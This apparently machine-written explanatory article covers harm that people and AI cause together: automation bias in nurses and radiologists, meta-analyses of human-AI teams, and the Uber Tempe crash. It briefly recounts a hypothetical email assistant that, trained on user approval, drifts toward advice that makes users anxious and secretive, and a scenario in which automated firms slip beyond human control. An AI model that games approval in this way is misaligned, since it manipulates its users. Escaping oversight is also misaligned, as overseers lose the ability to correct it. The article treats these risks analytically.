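# How people and AI systems cause harm together

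## What it means for people and AI to cause harm together

Joint harm is harm that people and an AI system cause by working together and that is greater than either would have caused alone. The AI may be a program that scores hospital patients for risk, or a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and answers questions, writes and operates software. The people may be its users, its supervisors or a whole department that acts on its output. A combined system consists of the people and AI tools that work on one task, along with the procedures and incentives that link them. Examples include a ward with a warning program and one person with a chatbot.

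A harm is joint only when a person and an AI together do more damage than either would have done alone. A fraudster whose letters would have fooled the same victims without an AI's help has committed ordinary fraud. If an AI wrecks a database while nobody is steering or checking it, that is an ordinary malfunction.

Both baselines are awkward in practice. Nobody can rerun a real accident without the AI, so what the person would have done alone can only be estimated. An experiment can do better by giving the AI to some people and withholding it from others. The AI acting alone is often odd to imagine, since a chatbot with no user does nothing. In such cases the AI's baseline is zero, so any harm exceeds it, and the comparison depends entirely on what the person would have done without the AI.

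### One reviewer, one AI, two arrangements

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, imagines a laboratory in which, working separately, a human reviewer misses 20% of hazards and an AI assistant misses 30%. If both check everything and either can raise the alarm, a hazard gets through only when both miss it. If their misses are independent, this happens to 6% of hazards (0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06).

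Suppose instead that the laboratory, to save time, has the reviewer look only at what the AI flags. A hazard is now dealt with only if the AI flags it and the reviewer then recognises it. That happens 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the time, so 44 hazards in 100 get through. The same person and the same software do worse together than either would alone. Even a reviewer who recognised every flagged hazard would never see the 30 that the AI missed.

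The 6% figure assumes independence, meaning that the hazards the AI misses are no harder for the reviewer to catch than any others. The reviewer then catches 24 of the AI's 30 misses, and 6 get through. But those 30 may be more obscure, and if the reviewer catches only half of them, 15 get through. If the AI also misses every hazard that the reviewer misses, 20 get through, the same number as if the reviewer had worked alone.

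Overlap of that kind can eliminate the benefit of a second checker, but the pair will do worse than the reviewer alone only if the AI changes how the reviewer checks. A reviewer who assumes there is no hazard when the AI flags none may check less carefully. If that reviewer catches fewer than 10 of the 30 hazards the AI missed, more than 20 get through, and the laboratory would have done better without the software. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available evidence shows that it is wrong.

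Radpour expects human and AI errors to be mostly unrelated when the AI only advises, because software doesn't tire or get used to small violations after months of routine. By the same arithmetic, a night-shift reviewer who catches only half of the hazards would miss 15% with the AI's help. Unrelated errors are plausible when the reviewer is tired, but less so when the reviewer defers to the AI, which Radpour himself names as the most dangerous case. He calculates his projected gains by multiplying the two miss rates, which assumes the errors are independent, and he doesn't test that assumption. He also treats false alarms as mere friction, but *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a review of how such partnerships fail, describes alert fatigue, in which staff receive so many warnings that they begin to ignore them. Studies could measure how far real pairs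 fall short of the ideal 6% miss rate, for instance by observing nurses who receive a warning score that is sometimes wrong.

### Three routes to joint harm

In the laboratory the damage comes along what one can call the error route: the pair makes more errors than its better member, and in bad arrangements more than either. (A pair that missed 25 hazards in 100 would sit in between. It would beat the AI alone, so the harm would not be joint in the strict sense, but whoever set it up would still have lost something by not leaving the job to the reviewer.)

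A British visa scandal shows that people can also adopt a system's errors outside arithmetic. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) recounts how the testing organisation ETS used voice-recognition software to find people who had sent a stand-in to their English test. The software flagged 97% of the recordings, which should have cast doubt on the software. Two members of staff had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid. They agreed in more than half of the flagged cases and classed the rest as questionable, and the UK government cancelled thousands of visas based on the results. The software could not invalidate a result by itself, and staff who listened to the recordings without it would be very unlikely to have suspected nearly every candidate.

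In the capability route, by contrast, a person and an AI can together do something harmful that neither could do alone, usually because the person supplies a purpose and the AI supplies a skill. Neither has to make a mistake. The important measure is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the other resources they already had.

In the feedback route, each side's output pushes the other further into error. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, describes a hypothetical email assistant trained on users' approval. Users approve most of suggestions that make them nervous about the person they are writing to. The assistant therefore drifts towards advice that encourages secrecy and caution, its users grow more anxious and easier to offend, and it takes years for anyone to notice. Such loops matter because their effects compound.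 An error that grows by 20% with each exchange is about six times as large after ten exchanges, while one that shrinks by 20% each time falls to about a tenth of its original size.

Good teamwork can therefore reduce harm or increase it. It reduces harm on the error route, because a reviewer who knows when to distrust the AI will catch more errors. It increases harm on the capability route, because an assistant that quickly grasps what its user wants is also more useful to a forger. On the feedback route, the effect depends on what teamwork means, since ready agreement speeds the drift and a partner who checks outside evidence stops it. A company that reports only how smoothly people work with its product has said very little about how much harm they might do with it.

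### Where the idea comes from

Researchers were studying machines and their operators as single units long before there were chatbots. In *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, Chen and Metcalf trace one line of this research to a British coal mine after the Second World War. The owner had brought in large machines that should have raised output per worker, but slowdowns by unhappy miners were offsetting the gain. Researchers from the Tavistock Institute found that the miners had worked in small, stable teams, paid by weight, and that the machines had broken up the teams. They concluded that the machinery and the miners' social life had to be understood as a single system, which they called a "socio-technical system". In current use, a sociotechnical system is technology together with the people, rules, incentives and organisations that determine what it does in practice.

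Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who study how people work with machines, applied similar thinking to operators and their equipment. Hollnagel defines a joint cognitive system as two or more systems considered together, at least one of which can control what it does. The performance of the whole is what matters, and describing the parts is not enough to explain it. In the laboratory, for example, nobody could tell from the figures "80%" and "70%" whether 6 hazards would get through or 44.

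The sociologist Charles Perrow came to the subject through the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. According to the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, four failures coincided, any one of which staff could easily have handled. Together they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made things worse by doing what they had trained to do. Perrow traced the accident to two features of the plant's design: its parts could affect one another in ways nobody had foreseen (interactive complexity), and trouble spread between them before anyone could step in (tight coupling). He argued that occasional serious accidents are normal in systems with both features, however hard people try to prevent them.

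Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, think Perrow is too pessimistic because he considered only one remedy, redundancy. He was right that redundancy, which means backups and extra checks, adds complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed for extra safety broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. But designers can also remove a hazard, simplify the system or loosen the links between its parts. This dispute matters for any plan to make AI safe by having a person check its work, or to have AI check a person's work, because a second checker is a form of redundancy. Adding one helps only if the first checker keeps working as before.

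### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has given the most usable account of how a system can do harm when none of its parts has broken. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), she treats safety as a problem of control. The basic unit is the control loop, in which a controller acts on a process and uses what it learns about the results to correct its actions.

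In home heating, for example, the room is the process, the thermostat is the controller, and the thermometer supplies feedback. The thermostat holds a value for the room's temperature, which engineers call its process model, and switches on the boiler when that value is below 19 degrees. If somebody puts a lamp beside the thermometer, the reading rises to 23, the boiler stays off and the room gets cold. The thermometer has correctly measured the air around it and the thermostat has correctly applied its rule, but the process model no longer matches the room.

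Lecture notes on Leveson's method from MIT OpenCourseWare list four ways in which a controller's action can be unsafe. The controller may fail to give a command that safety requires, or give an unsafe one. It may also give a suitable command too early or too late, or stop the action too soon or continue it too long. The lamp causes a missing command, and a thermometer that responds slowly to changes in the room's temperature would cause a late one.

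The 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, followed the same pattern on a much larger scale. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene. Everyone believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst, which had been true until the catalyst's composition changed. The operators had no display of how fast the temperature was rising, thought the start was too slow, and added heat. Meanwhile, a protective device shut a line to keep liquid out of the flare, which trapped the gas that was raising the pressure, and the vessels burst. Leveson stresses that the safety devices had worked as designed up to that point.

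A person can take the thermostat's place in such a loop, and an AI can take the thermometer's. This happens in the laboratory where the reviewer sees only flagged hazards. Everything the reviewer knows about the hazards there comes from the AI, and nothing in the loop would reveal a mistake. Leveson expects AI to worsen a problem that plant operators already have. They used to run the machinery by following set procedures, but now they mostly supervise automation that runs it, so they have to work out what state the system is in before they can act.

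### Sorting harms by mechanism and by accountability

Hoffmann, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), identified six mechanisms of harm by reading more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses.

| Mechanism | How the harm comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Developers build a system for a harmful purpose | Apps that make sexual images of people without their consent |
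| AI misuse | Users do harm with a system against its developers' intentions | Criminals who write malware with ChatGPT |
| Attacks on AI systems | An attacker causes the system to misbehave | Prompts that get round a chatbot's safeguards |
| AI failures | The system makes errors, malfunctions or shows bias | An Arkansas program that miscalculated disabled people's hours of home care |
| Failures of human oversight | People in charge do not notice or overrule the system's errors | The ETS staff and the flagged voice recordings |
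| Integration harm | A working system has bad side effects in the setting where people use it | Starbucks scheduling software that left staff with unpredictable hours |

To check the list, Hoffmann sorted a fresh random sample of 200 incidents, and AI failure played a part in 89 of them. Such cases can also be joint harms, since an incident can involve several mechanisms at once, as Hoffmann says. The label "AI failure" fits many events in which a person acted on the system's error. One of her examples is COMPAS, a program that scored defendants' risk of reoffending and wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. Judges used the scores, and one admitted giving a longer sentence because of them. The database also relies on news reports, so it probably undercounts dull harms such as bad shift schedules.

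Hoffmann concludes that each mechanism needs its own remedies. Ahmed and colleagues add that remedies interfere with one another. For example, designers attach explanations to an AI's advice so that users can judge it, but busy users who cannot take in the explanations may trust the advice more.

Critch and Russell classify harms by accountability, using a series of yes-or-no questions. If no single unified group, such as a company or an army, is mainly accountable for the technology, the harm falls under diffusion of responsibility. If there is such a group but it did not expect the technology to have a major impact on society, the result is "bigger than expected". If the group expected a major impact but did not foresee a substantial risk, the result is "worse than expected". If it foresaw the risk and went ahead anyway, without intending harm, the type is willful indifference. If the creators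 intended harm, the type is criminal weaponization, or state weaponization if they act for a government.

Every question in the tree after the first is about the creators' intentions, so the tree has no separate category for a user who deliberately does harm with a well-meant product. The tree is better suited to harm where responsibility is spread across many people. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off US shares within minutes, before people stepped in and reversed the damage. Critch and Russell also tell a story in which the damage is permanent. Managers hand decisions to software because it is faster, firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that don't, and the automated firms come to trade mainly with one another. These firms end up using resources that people need to live, and by then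 nobody can stop them, even though each manager's choice was sensible on its own. Philosophers call the legal and moral side of this a responsibility gap, in which people suffer harm and nobody meets the usual conditions for being held responsible.

### Does every tool qualify?

This description may seem to fit any tool. A hammer doesn't break windows by itself, but a vandal can break more windows with a hammer than with bare hands. If tools do harm only when someone uses them, then every harm done with a tool is joint, and the category doesn't distinguish harms involving AI from harms involving other tools.

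The objection is half right about the capability route, and the answer is to compare a tool with the alternatives its user already has. A hammer adds almost nothing to what a vandal can do, because a vandal without one could use a brick. Similarly, a chatbot adds almost nothing if a search engine would have served the user as well. In some cases the AI adds something meaningful beyond the alternatives and in many it does not, so the category does distinguish between cases.

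The error and feedback routes need a tool that gives the user information that changes what the user does next. Maps, alarms and autopilots do this, unlike a hammer, so joint harm is older than AI. In 1995 an American Airlines crew approaching Cali, in Colombia, typed "R" into the flight computer for a radio beacon called Rozo, as their chart suggested. The computer took "R" to mean another beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains and crashed. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Leveson lists seven explanations for the link between the crew's request and the wrong entry, from a captain in a hurry to the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation databases. Each fully accounts for the link. An LLM differs from that flight computer in degree. It will give an opinion on nearly anything, in fluent sentences, and its next answer depends on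 the user's last reply.

The category is also useful in practice because some harms can be prevented by changing how the person and the AI system work together, without changing either one. The laboratory that misses 44 hazards in 100 could retrain its reviewer or buy better software. It could also have the reviewer look at everything, and it would then miss about 6 in 100 if the reviewer stayed as careful as before.

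## Nurses given a warning score that is sometimes wrong

The laboratory calculation was based on the assumption that the reviewer stays just as skilled when an AI joins in. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, who study systems engineering at Ohio State University, tested what happens to nurses when they work with an AI. Their experiment, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025, is among the largest of its kind, according to the university's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025). It used an early-warning tool, which is software that estimates from a patient's data how likely that patient is to need emergency care. Nurses who watch many patients at once use such tools to decide whom to see first.

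*How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (Ohio State University, 2025) describes a study of 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant judged ten historical intensive-care cases, as if monitoring the patients remotely. Every case included a display of the patient's demographic details, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI added nothing to this display in one condition, a prediction in another, annotations in a third, and both in the fourth. The prediction was a percentage for how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, and the annotations highlighted data relevant to the patient's condition.

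Participants rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. Good judgement means giving higher ratings to patients who are heading for an emergency than to the rest, so the researchers used the gap between the two groups' ratings without AI as a baseline. For example, if unaided participants rate emergencies at 7 on average and other patients at 3, the gap is 4 points. A wrong prediction that lowers the rating of an emergency by 4 points then makes judgement 100% worse, because the patient gets the rating that unaided participants would give to someone who is fine.

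*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better than unaided when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. With the invented ratings above, the most correct predictions would raise an emergency's rating from 7 to between 9.1 and 9.7, and the most misleading would lower it to between 2.2 and 3.2.

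The annotations did little to prevent this, even where the highlighted data did not support the prediction. Adding them to the prediction made no significant difference, and showing them alone had a similar but weaker effect. Rayo told Ohio State University that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, had overwhelmed any effect of the annotations.

### Why this counts as joint harm

The algorithm performed poorly on some routine cases that participants handled easily without it. When participants saw misleading predictions for those cases, they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa. They saw the same vital signs and laboratory results as the unaided group, so the predictions must have made the difference.

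The AI's own baseline is zero, as with a chatbot that has no user, because this tool only gave advice. (A hospital could also let the software decide by itself which patients get attention. It would then make the same mistakes on those cases, and adding a nurse who followed the score would merely fail to correct them.)

An average can hide all of this. Suppose a tool made only the best and worst kinds of prediction, with effects at the middle of each range, a gain of 60% and a loss of 108%. If it misled nurses about 10 patients in 100, their judgement would still improve by 43% on average. A hospital that looked only at this average would buy the tool, even though its nurses would then judge those 10 patients worse than before. The average would stay positive until about 36 predictions in 100 were misleading.

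The researchers chose cases on which the algorithm did well, moderately well and badly, an approach they call joint activity testing. The experiment therefore measured how much a bad prediction harms a nurse's judgement, but not how often a nurse in a working hospital would see one. It also ended with the rating. The nurses could not go and look at the patient or ask a colleague, and no patient was at risk. The analysis allowed for differences in clinical experience, but twelve licensed nurses are too few to establish how practising nurses would respond.

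### How a wrong score changes a judgement

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong output, as when a nurse hurries to a stable patient because of a high score. An error of omission is overlooking a problem because the system did not flag it.

The researchers' article in AI Frontiers describes a hypothetical nurse on a night shift in an understaffed surgical wing. Alarms have been going off for hours, most of them for no reason. The dashboard labels one patient "low risk", and the nurse moves on. Minutes later, that patient's oxygen plunges. The software had missed that the patient's heart rate was climbing slowly over several hours.

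The label is quicker to read than the chart, so it can become the nurse's starting estimate. The nurse then reads the chart with that estimate in mind, and it influences their judgement, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A pulse slightly higher than an hour ago may or may not mean trouble, but next to the words "low risk" it looks unimportant. There now seems little reason to check the earlier readings, which would expose the mistake. Nothing on the screen distinguishes this wrong label from the many correct ones before it, and the nurse leaves with what feels like an independent judgement. The results fit this sequence, though the experiment recorded only the final rating.

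Researchers can measure the pull of the anchor if they collect a person's estimate both before and after the advice. The standard measure is the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a nurse first rates a patient 7, the AI's advice amounts to a 2, and the nurse settles on 4, the weight given to the advice is (4 − 7) / (2 − 7) = 0.6. A weight of 0 means the nurse ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the nurse adopted it completely. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which the weight is usually about 0.3, and a study of family doctors using AI to assess cancer risk in which it was 0.54.

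Someone who gets independent advice from a competent source should generally move about halfway towards it, so giving advice a large weight is not in itself a mistake. It becomes a problem when the weight stays high for bad advice. This seems to have happened in the nurse experiment, where participants did not reliably recognise which predictions were right and which were wrong.

Follow-up analyses by Morey, Rayo and Woods suggest that the participants were trying, had not consciously handed over the decision, and thought about the patients differently once a prediction was on the screen. The researchers write that neither laziness nor deliberate delegation explains their results. A lazy nurse skips the chart to save effort, and would do better if checking were easier or rewarded. A nurse who delegates has chosen to let the software decide, which can be sensible if the software is better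 at the job.

Effort did matter in a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, and also when they viewed AI favourably. People can be misled by human advice too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis by Sánchez (2026), cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. A nurse misled by a score may be making much the same mistake as a junior doctor who accepts a consultant's wrong opinion, but the same software can give wrong scores on every ward at once.

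### Does experience protect people?

Nursing students might be easy to mislead because they are students. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had examined the role of experience with 27 radiologists at three levels of it. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms and assigned each one a BI-RADS category, a standard code that helps doctors decide what to do next. With each mammogram they saw a suggested category that appeared to come from an AI. The suggestions were all correct for the first 10 mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

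| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a release from RSNA, which publishes the journal. The three groups were almost equally accurate when the advice was good, but when it was bad, the very experienced group gave the right answer more than twice as often as the beginners. They still got more than half of those cases wrong.

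The drop of 37 to 60 percentage points overstates the harm because it compares results under good advice with results under bad advice. Good advice presumably helped some readers do better than they would have alone, so part of the drop is the loss of that help. Sánchez adds that the AI was not real, that the answers had no consequences, and that 12 errors in 40 is far more than real systems make. The experiment established that bad advice can sway radiologists at every level, but it did not estimate how much this matters in ordinary screening.

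A 2026 eye-tracking study came closer to a fair test because the same readers worked with and without AI. Ten readers from the British National Health Service examined 60 mammograms. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the AI missed a cancer in 14 of these and raised a false alarm in another 14. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% without AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that in these cases the readers looked less often and for less time. This is an error of omission, in which the absence of a prompt drew attention away from the cancer. The size of the drop is uncertain because the study had only ten readers and used cases chosen to contain many errors. The conference abstract, *Automation bias in action*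 (2026), recommends that designers take the effect into account when they set the AI's threshold for raising a prompt.

In one small study, experience did seem to protect readers fully against an AI's false marks. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on scans where an AI had marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel of the brain, that was not there. Inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 such readings unremarkable when working alone, but only 7 of 30 after seeing the false mark. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Experience may have helped more here than in mammography because an expert can inspect and reject a mark on a particular vessel, whereas a BI-RADS category is a conclusion about the whole image.

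Training in how AI works does not fully protect people from its errors. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. The researchers planted serious errors in ChatGPT's suggestions on three of the cases for half of the physicians, and these physicians reasoned significantly worse than the others. The trial included no untrained physicians, who might have done even worse, so it could not determine whether the course helped.

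### How often people follow bad advice

Participants in these experiments receive a lot of bad advice, and studies that count how often people give in to such advice report much smaller numbers. In an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. AI help made them more accurate overall, but it also led them to abandon a correct answer for a wrong one at a rate of about 7%. Earlier studies in other branches of medicine had found rates of 6% to 11%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger, because hurried experts relied more on the AI.

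In that experiment, experts who felt sure of themselves when working alone relied less on the AI, as did those with more professional experience, while those who felt sure of themselves when using the AI relied on it more. A supervisor who asks nurses whether they feel confident in their assisted decisions may therefore get the most reassuring answers from the nurses who rely most on the score.

Many people make the opposite error and reject AI advice that is correct. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 1,592 members of the public. The public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The experiment measured only errors of commission, so it could not detect people who stop looking when an AI gives no warning. Still, the results are a reason not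 to assume that people normally trust machines blindly.

These rates depend heavily on how often the advice is wrong, so no single figure applies to all hospitals. Some systems in real use are worse than an experimenter would be likely to design. Sánchez cites an independent check of the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that hundreds of American hospitals had adopted to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Across 38,455 hospital stays, the program missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false.

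### What hundreds of experiments show together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, nearly all with older, non-generative AI. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together, and testing for joint harm requires all three measurements. Many of the experiments tried several arrangements, so together they yielded 370 effect sizes.

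The experiments had measured different things, from error rates to the quality of a text, so the researchers converted every result to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups:

g = J × (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

J is a correction for small samples, approximately 1 − 3/(4N − 9) for N participants in total. With 40 participants it is 0.98, so it hardly matters except in very small experiments. If scores on a test typically differ from the average by about 10 points, a g of 0.5 means one group scored about 5 points higher than the other on average. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

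People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23). In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, the type that writes text and makes images, using almost entirely different studies. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, pairs beat people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of these effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI alone, and in those the pairs did worse than the better of the two by 0.35.

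Most of this shortfall is not joint harm, because the pair still does better than one of its members would alone. The laboratory pair that missed 25 hazards in 100 is one example, and a trial that Sánchez describes is another. In the trial, fifty physicians diagnosed difficult written cases. Their median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The 2024 analysis found that the outcome depended strongly on whether people or the AI did better alone. The pair beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One group of researchers ran the same set-up on several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time in each. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's own 73%. They identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro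 and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at recognizing when the AI is wrong.

The bird experiment averages accuracy over a whole task, while the nurse experiment separates out the cases on which the AI was wrong. That is why the bird result seems to clash with that of the nurses, who did worst on cases they could have handled well alone. The bird-watchers and their AI still misidentified 10 birds in 100, and the people may well have recognised some of those without help. Neither the average of 90% nor a g of 0.46 would show such errors.

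The type of work also mattered. In the 2024 analysis, pairs did worse than the better partner alone when they had to choose among fixed options (g = −0.27), as nurses and radiologists do. For open-ended work such as writing, the estimate was positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In the 2026 data, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the job. Generative AI also helped people more when it explained its answers, whereas in 2024 neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence had made a significant difference. The 2024 results therefore give little support to Dratsch's suggestion that showing the AI's confidence could be a safeguard for radiologists. The 2026 patterns need testing in further experiments, because Vaccaro and colleagues ran many comparisons without correcting for their number, and features such as explanations and task type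 tend to occur together.

AI agents did nearly all the work for the 2026 analysis. They followed citations to 15,495 records, kept 2,403 after reading the abstracts, and took figures from the 420 papers that met the criteria. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. An auditing agent using another company's model agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers. It found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes taken from 30 papers. These checks are small, and two models can miss the same errors. If an agent wrongly discards a study early on, that study is also missing from every later step.

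Two other limits matter more for the nurses. The 2026 update excluded simple predictive models, which include many hospital warning scores, so it does not replace the 2024 evidence on tools like theirs. The results also vary greatly between experiments, so an average across experiments on fake reviews, birds and essays is a poor forecast for any particular ward.

### An alert in a working hospital

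In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) studied a warning score in use on four general wards at Stanford Hospital in 2021 and 2022. Every 15 minutes, the software combined 31 clinical measures into a score from 0 to 100. When a patient's score reached 65, the software alerted the patient's nurse and physician, who were to meet briefly, go through a checklist of possible causes and consider preventive steps.

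Patients who set off the alert were sicker than those who did not, so the researchers used a method called regression discontinuity, comparing patients whose scores peaked just below 65 with those whose scores peaked just above it. A patient who peaks at 64.8 is about as ill as one who peaks at 65.1, but only the second gets an alert, so a sudden change in outcomes at 65 probably comes from the alert.

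Of 9,938 patients, 963 had a highest score within 7 points of the threshold of 65. For patients right at the threshold, the alert and the meeting together reduced escalations by an estimated 10.4 percentage points, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 20.1 points. An escalation meant a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care, or a cardiac or respiratory arrest. The interval began to include zero when the researchers counted patients more than 9 points from the threshold. They found no significant fall in deaths. Before the alert went live, escalations on the same wards showed no significant jump at 65, which makes a coincidence less likely. An older randomised trial of warning alerts found no significant effect on transfers to intensive care.

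The score was not very accurate. In an earlier check at the hospital, using a threshold of 65, about one alert in five came before a real escalation, and the alerts caught about one escalation in five (20% precision and recall). The procedure around the score probably explains how it could still help. A false alert led only to a short meeting between a nurse and a doctor, and the checklist had them look for a cause in the patient's condition. In the Ohio experiment, by contrast, participants got a percentage for every patient, even when it was falsely reassuring, and had no colleague to talk to.

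The Stanford method could not detect the harm that automation bias would cause, because all the patients were on wards that had the alert. If staff had begun to pay less attention to patients without an alert, those scoring just below 65 would have fared worse than before, and the comparison would have made this look like a benefit of the alert.

A Swedish trial of AI in breast screening avoided that problem by randomly assigning 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or the standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. If radiologists had looked less carefully where the AI gave no warning, more cancers should have been found between screening rounds. There was no sign of such an increase. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a difference small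 enough to be due to chance. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

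## Drivers, partly automated cars and who is held responsible

In a partly automated car, the software acts by itself and the person has a few seconds to notice and correct a mistake, whereas a nurse who gets a wrong score still decides what to do next. This arrangement failed in two fatal crashes in the United States, one involving a paid safety driver in a prototype and the other an ordinary owner in his own car. The legal outcomes for the drivers and the companies were very different in the two cases.

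### Tempe, Arizona, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road lit by streetlights, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself along a mapped route, with a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

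| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way | Car at 44 mph; Vasquez has just looked down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Car leaves a curve; an attentive driver would now have Herzberg in view |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Standing still, or along the next lane | |
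| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way | Software registers an emergency and holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way | Alarm sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | Vasquez takes the wheel at 39 mph |

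The sensors detected Herzberg in time, but the software discarded an object's past positions whenever it changed the object's label. A program needs at least two positions to work out which way something is moving, so after each new label the software treated Herzberg, who was walking steadily across the road, as a new object with no known speed. While a label lasted, the software predicted that she would move as objects with that label usually do, and vehicles and bicycles usually travel along their lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross mid-block only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

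Even the correct prediction, 1.2 seconds before impact, did not lead to hard braking. Uber had built in a one-second pause, which it called action suppression, because false alarms could otherwise make the car brake hard unnecessarily. It also limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared. A car braking that hard from 43 mph needs about 27 metres to stop, and Herzberg was about 22 metres away. When the permitted braking could not prevent a collision, the system was designed to sound an alarm and slow the car gently, not to brake hard to reduce the impact. The car alerted Vasquez only after the pause, a fifth of a second before it hit Herzberg.

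An ordinary XC90 of that year had collision warning and emergency braking. Uber's design switched both off whenever its software was driving, because Uber's radar used the same frequencies as Volvo's and the braking system had no way to prioritise commands from two sources. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk. With no response from the driver, the car's emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British test centre, repeated the test with a real car and a dummy, which the car either avoided or hit only after slowing down a lot.

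Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start responding and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

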